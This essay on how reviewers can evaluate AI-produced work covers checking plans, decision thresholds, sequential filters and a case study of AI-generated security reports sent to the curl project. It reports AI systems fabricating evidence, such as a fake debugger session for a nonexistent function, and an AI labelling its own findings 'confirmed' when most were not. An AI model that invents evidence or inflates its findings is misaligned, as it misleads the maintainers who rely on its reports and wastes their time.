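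A reviewer needs only one serious fault to justify rejecting a plan, and a critic can often point it out, but approval is justified only if no serious fault remains. Suppose a plan has ten parts, and each independently has a 5% chance of containing a fault that the reviewer misses. The chance of missing at least one fault is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Christiano's claim seems right about many individual faults, but Wentworth and Yudkowsky are right that being able to recognise faults does not guarantee finding them all. For the same reason, it is usually easy to check an AI critic's report that something is missing from a plan, but not its report that nothing is missing.

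### Research without a test

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. In "number-go-up" research, people can measure progress with a score, as in the weak-to-strong experiments that Claude agents ran for Anthropic. In "normal science", people have to interpret the results, but experiments or formal proofs help. In "conceptual research", such as arguments about how a future AI system would behave, neither experiments nor proofs help much. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic about evaluating AI work of the first two kinds and more worried about the third.

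Carlsmith separates conceptual research from normal science by how people check a result, not by the kind of thinking that produced it. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but he doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could test its predictions. By the same standard, the allergy plan is mostly normal science, since staff can test the conversion. A plan that depends on how an untested AI system will behave once it has real power is closer to conceptual research.

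Some critics think the boundary is less clear, because normal science also depends on noticing what an experiment really measures. In one of their examples, two methods for timing how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal give different results, about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating each experiment confirms its own figure. The conflict disappears once someone realises that one method may measure how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between cells, which can happen before reabsorption. Carlsmith replies that people could test this explanation once somebody had suggested it. That is a good defence of the boundary, but a reviewer still can't tell from successful experiments whether people have missed an important explanation.

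One way to evaluate open-ended research is to ask someone who has already worked on the question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) calls this a shadow evaluation. The researchers give an AI agent the question behind an unpublished paper, but not the paper, and the people who wrote that paper evaluate the agent's work.

A developer who tests an AI system by submitting its papers to conferences could submit many, because generating papers is inexpensive, and report only the acceptances. A shadow evaluation avoids this problem because researchers fix the question in advance. They can also repeat the procedure with new papers and stronger models.

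The graders know the question unusually well, so they are more likely than an ordinary referee to notice a missing consideration. But they have spent months on their own approach and may undervalue a different one, as grant evaluators may do with novel proposals. Their answer may also be wrong, especially if the question is conceptual and no experiment has tested it. One remedy would be to have them explain each objection and let another specialist judge whether it would still apply if their approach were mistaken.

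Enough shadow evaluations could give a reviewer a base rate, though they can't show whether a particular untried plan will work. If experts judged an AI system's answers sound on 12 of 20 comparable questions, a reviewer could start with an estimate near 60%. With only 20 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* covers two case studies, which is far too few for such an estimate.

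## Sorting many submissions with limited attention

A reviewer who receives a new submission every day can't spend weeks on each, as they could with a single important plan, and time spent on hollow submissions leaves less for correct ones. The reviewer has to decide how much certainty is enough and which submissions to drop without a full review.

### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose that approving a correct solution gains B, approving a failing one loses L, and rejecting either changes nothing. If the solution has probability p of being correct, approving it gains on average:

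pB − (1 − p)L

Approving a submission has a positive expected value when p, its chance of working, is greater than L/(L + B), where L is the harm from a failure and B is the benefit from a success. If the harm equals the benefit, the reviewer should approve anything that is more likely than not to work. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and if it is a ninth of the benefit, the threshold is 10%. A 60% chance of working may be enough for a program that recommends films but is far too low for one that converts a hospital's allergy records.

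The reviewer should approve when the odds, p/(1 − p), exceed L/B. The evidence therefore needs a likelihood ratio greater than L/B divided by the odds before any checks. If the loss from a failure (L) is nine times the gain from a success (B) and the base rate is 10% (odds of 1:9), the ratio has to exceed 81. Two independent checks with a ratio of 10 each would be enough, because their ratios multiply to 100.

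The reviewer can also investigate before deciding. Suppose an investigation takes time worth c and always reveals whether the solution works. Investigating then gains pB − c on average, which is better than rejecting the submission unread if c is less than pB, and better than approving it unread if c is less than (1 − p)L. If a submission has a 5% chance of being correct, investigating beats rejecting only if a correct solution is worth more than 20 times c. At 15%, it has to be worth only about seven times c. For a busy reviewer, c includes the value of the work they put off. If they can't investigate every submission worth investigating, they should start with those that have the highest pB/c, the expected gain relative to the value of the time spent.

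### Cheap checks first

In *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026) prove that independent checks take the least time on average when they are ordered by the time each takes divided by its probability of rejecting a submission, lowest first. If a two-minute check rejects half of all submissions and a one-hour check rejects 80%, their ratios are 4 and 75. Running the short check first takes 2 + 0.5 × 60 = 32 minutes per submission on average, while the reverse order takes 60 + 0.2 × 2 = 60.4 minutes.

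This rule only minimizes time, so it would put a coin toss first, since a coin toss takes no time and rejects half of the submissions. A later check can catch a failing submission that an earlier one passed, but it can't recover a correct submission that an earlier one rejected. Early checks therefore need to reject few correct submissions as well as be quick. *Crowd-based Multi-Predicate Screening of Papers in Literature Reviews* (2018) points out that false rejections also accumulate from stage to stage. Five independent checks that each pass 95% of correct submissions together pass only 77%.

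Adding a stage has another drawback when the number of places is fixed. If a conference with room for 50 papers adds a second round that eliminates some, the first round must let through more than 50. *Dynamic screening* (2022) calls this a hidden cost, because reviewers must lower the bar in the first round and may end up with weaker submissions.

### One filter, two base rates

Take 1,000 submissions and a filter that passes 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the invalid ones.

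| | 5% valid | 15% valid |
|---|---|---|
| Valid submissions that pass | 45 of 50 | 135 of 150 |
| Invalid submissions that pass | 190 of 950 | 170 of 850 |
| Total that pass | 235 | 305 |
| Share of those that are valid | 19% | 44% |

If a full review takes three hours, the reviewer spends almost 16 hours per valid submission found at the lower base rate and about seven at the higher one. Without the filter, the figures would be 60 and 20 hours. The filter saves time in both cases, but at the higher base rate it rejects 15 valid submissions instead of five. If submissions have improved, a reviewer may want to loosen the filter.

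The base rate can also determine whether to approve a submission that passes the filter. If a failure does half as much harm as a success does good, approval is justified when the probability of success is above 33%. Such a submission would meet that threshold at the higher base rate but not at the lower one.

### Polished reports to curl

The maintainers of curl saw both of these base rates within about a year. curl is a free program and library for transferring data over networks, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about 30 billion installations. Its maintainers give priority to reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. In 2019 they began paying for such reports through a bug bounty on the platform HackerOne.

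Stenberg (2024), in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, wrote that 64 of the 415 reports up to then (15%) had identified real vulnerabilities and another 77 had described ordinary bugs or similar problems. Bad reports had usually been easy to spot. But in December 2023 someone reported a buffer overflow (a write past the end of the memory set aside for it) that did not exist. The report was in good English, included a proposed fix and looked better than most first reports. Stenberg read the code three times in 19 minutes without finding the flaw, then spent part of the day asking the reporter about it.

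Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that by July 2025 only about 5% of that year's vulnerability reports to curl had turned out to be genuine. About 20% were what he called AI slop, worthless reports generated with AI. Three or four people spent half an hour to three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. With one genuine report in 20, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability. Some of its seven members might have only three hours a week for curl.

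By then, polish had become a warning sign. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports a talk in which Stenberg listed features that made him suspicious, such as perfect English, excessive politeness, capitalised titles, too many bullet points and great length. His example was a May 2025 report about HTTP/3, a protocol for loading web pages. It included a supposed demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a running program, but the debugger session was fake and the supposedly faulty function didn't exist in curl. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes the same problem across bug bounties, with reports that look convincing at first but contain fabricated evidence.

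These features did not prove that a report was false. Stenberg noted in 2024 that people who aren't fluent in English use AI to write or translate reports of real flaws. Open Source Security (2025) describes a curl policy that accepted translation as a legitimate use of AI.

The curl bug bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that more than 15% of reports were confirmed in earlier years, but fewer than 5% from the start of 2025.

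### More reports, and better ones

The number of reports fell substantially in February. But curl had moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so Stenberg could not tell how much of the drop was due to the end of the bounty (*curl security moves again*, 2026). The project returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports have been practically gone since spring 2026, although his weekly emails from *[Daniel's week] August 1, 2026* onwards mention a slop report in mid-August. By late April the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15–16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Since the confirmed share had also tripled, there were about six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix.

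Ending the bounty can't be the main reason for the improvement. In an informal poll by Stenberg, maintainers from more than 20 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and git, said they had seen the same change. Better AI tools are a more likely cause, since they affected all the projects at once. But some programmes still had trouble months later. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) notes that Google paused product vulnerability submissions to its open-source reward programme on 1 October, amid what a headline called an "AI spam surge".

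Better reports did not reduce the work for curl's maintainers. They can close a false report once they have refuted it, but for a real one they have to assess the danger, write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish a warning. By late May they were receiving more than one report a day. Stenberg's wife told him for the first time that she was concerned about his working hours.

### Five "confirmed" vulnerabilities

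Even a good report can exaggerate its findings. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its new model Mythos because it considered the model dangerously good at finding security flaws. On 6 May someone who had used Mythos to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code sent the project a report listing five "confirmed security vulnerabilities".

After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with one of the five findings and rated it low severity. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the shortcomings. The AI system that produced the findings had itself labeled them "confirmed", so the label added little evidence. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. One code base is weak evidence for that, especially since earlier AI tools had already helped remove two or three hundred bugs from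 it.

A larger batch arrived on 5 November from OSS Scanner, a service through which Anthropic scans open-source software. It contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the team classified them as follows:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The completely wrong finding had the problem backwards. Its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it described, so approving that change would have been worse than ignoring the report.

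91% of the findings were real faults, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. A reviewer who used a single base rate for "AI reports" would either distrust good bug reports or believe too many security warnings. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the 15–16% from April, because curl had since raised its requirements for calling a minor flaw a vulnerability.

### Why curl can't ignore AI-written reports

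In May 2025, curl could have ignored every report that involved AI without missing any real vulnerability that it knew of. Willison (2025) quotes Stenberg saying then that the project had not seen "a single valid security report done with AI help". The first came in August 2025, from a Google team called Big Sleep. By mid-December, AI tools had found all three of the curl vulnerabilities awaiting publication, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. Two of the six reports that arrived that week were clearly slop, so ignoring reports that involved AI would by then have discarded both junk and reports of real flaws.

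In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months and that all of them involved AI, so ignoring reports that involved AI would mean ignoring every report. When every report involves AI, AI involvement has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 and can no longer help sort them.

One of those reports described the most serious curl flaw in three years. On 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic, using OSS Scanner, reported that a malicious server could in rare conditions run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The curl team rated the flaw high severity, a rating it had given only two others since 2021. As Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the team brought its next release forward to fix it.

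Tong's report included a package for reproducing the problem, and the team confirmed it on their own machines within hours. Such a working demonstration, or reproducer, is an outcome check that the author supplies and the reviewer runs. Building one used to be among the hardest parts of reporting a flaw, but Stenberg says it now takes "just a prompt or two". A reproducer is still useful evidence because, as Spence's condition requires, building one is much harder when the flaw doesn't exist.

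The reviewer has to run the reproducer. The fake HTTP/3 report appeared to contain a demonstration, but an AI system can invent debugger output pasted into a report. Even a working reproducer shows only that the program misbehaves, not that the bug endangers anyone. The 45 findings from OSS Scanner came with reproducers, but most were ordinary bugs. Stenberg complains that AI tools try strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. But rejecting every report without a reproducer would exclude some real flaws that are hard to trigger.

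Maintainers elsewhere also treat reports differently depending on what the AI did. *Copilot or Culprit?* examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Maintainers took more steps to validate reports that people had written with AI assistance, but followed up less when AI had discovered the bug. That may be a sensible use of their time, or they may be missing real bugs. Finding out would require checking a sample of the reports they left alone.

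### Raising the cost of a weak submission

Reviewers can also try to receive fewer bad submissions by removing the financial incentive to send them. Before AI, writing a plausible security report took enough effort to discourage most people who had found nothing. curl's bounty paid at least $500 for a real vulnerability, so even a report with a 1% chance of being valid was worth at least $5 on average, more than it costs to prompt a chatbot.

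A refundable deposit would be more selective. With a $500 reward and a $10 deposit that the project returns only for valid reports, the same person would lose $4.90 on average, while a researcher with a 50% chance of being right would still gain $245. But this calculation assumes that people know their chances. Stenberg thinks many of the reporters who sent slop believed they were helping. Someone who wrongly thinks they have an 80% chance of being right will pay the deposit.

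Stenberg decided against charging a fee because handling international payments and refunds would take work, and a fee would keep out some people who had found real problems. The table covers this and the other measures that the curl project tried or considered.

| Measure | Result at curl | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|
| Ending rewards | Fewer reports at first, but the platform changed too; reports later doubled | Researchers who need the income |
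| Asking about AI use | Worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it | Honest people, if an admission counts against them |
| Banning reporters | Easy to evade with a new account | Well-meaning people whom an AI system misled |
| Public ridicule | Some effect, but too little | Beginners who fear being wrong |
| Limits on number of reports or age of account | On Stenberg's wish list in February 2026 | Newcomers and very productive researchers |
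| Entry fee | Not tried | People who can't pay |

Ending rewards seems the most likely measure to have worked, but the evidence is weak. In HackerOne's figures, other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no significant increase in reports while curl's rose sharply, so bounties alone didn't cause curl's increase. Reports can also surge at projects that don't pay for them. According to Brockmeier, someone in Stenberg's audience had seen a 600% increase at a project that had never offered rewards.

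A per-person limit on submissions works only if each submitter can be identified. STOC can hold its authors to five papers each because they submit under their own names, but someone reporting flaws under a pseudonym can open a second account. An enforceable limit can also exclude the best contributors along with the worst. Engineers at Aisle, a company that makes AI security tools, found 35 published vulnerabilities in curl over about a year, and a limit of five a year would have blocked 30 of them.

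curl has had more success with making checks cheaper. About 200 automated tests and scans examine each proposed code change, and no person needs to look at it until it passes them. In January 2026 Stenberg credited this with sparing curl the flood of bad code that other projects had complained about. An author whose change fails can correct it and try again, so a false rejection isn't final. For security reports, curl's disclosure policy lists problems that the team doesn't count as vulnerabilities, such as small memory leaks and flaws in test code. A reporter can consult the list before writing anything, and a maintainer can use it to reject a report quickly and give a reason.

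When even that wasn't enough, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026, except from paying customers. This shut out both good and bad reporters, and a serious flaw could have gone unreported for a month. The maintainers had feared a backlog, but only seven reports arrived in the first week of August, one of which described a real, low-severity vulnerability.

Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public so that anyone can help assess and fix them. More serious reports remain private because attackers can read the public ones too. Stenberg doesn't expect public handling to reduce the work each report requires, but he hopes more people will share it.
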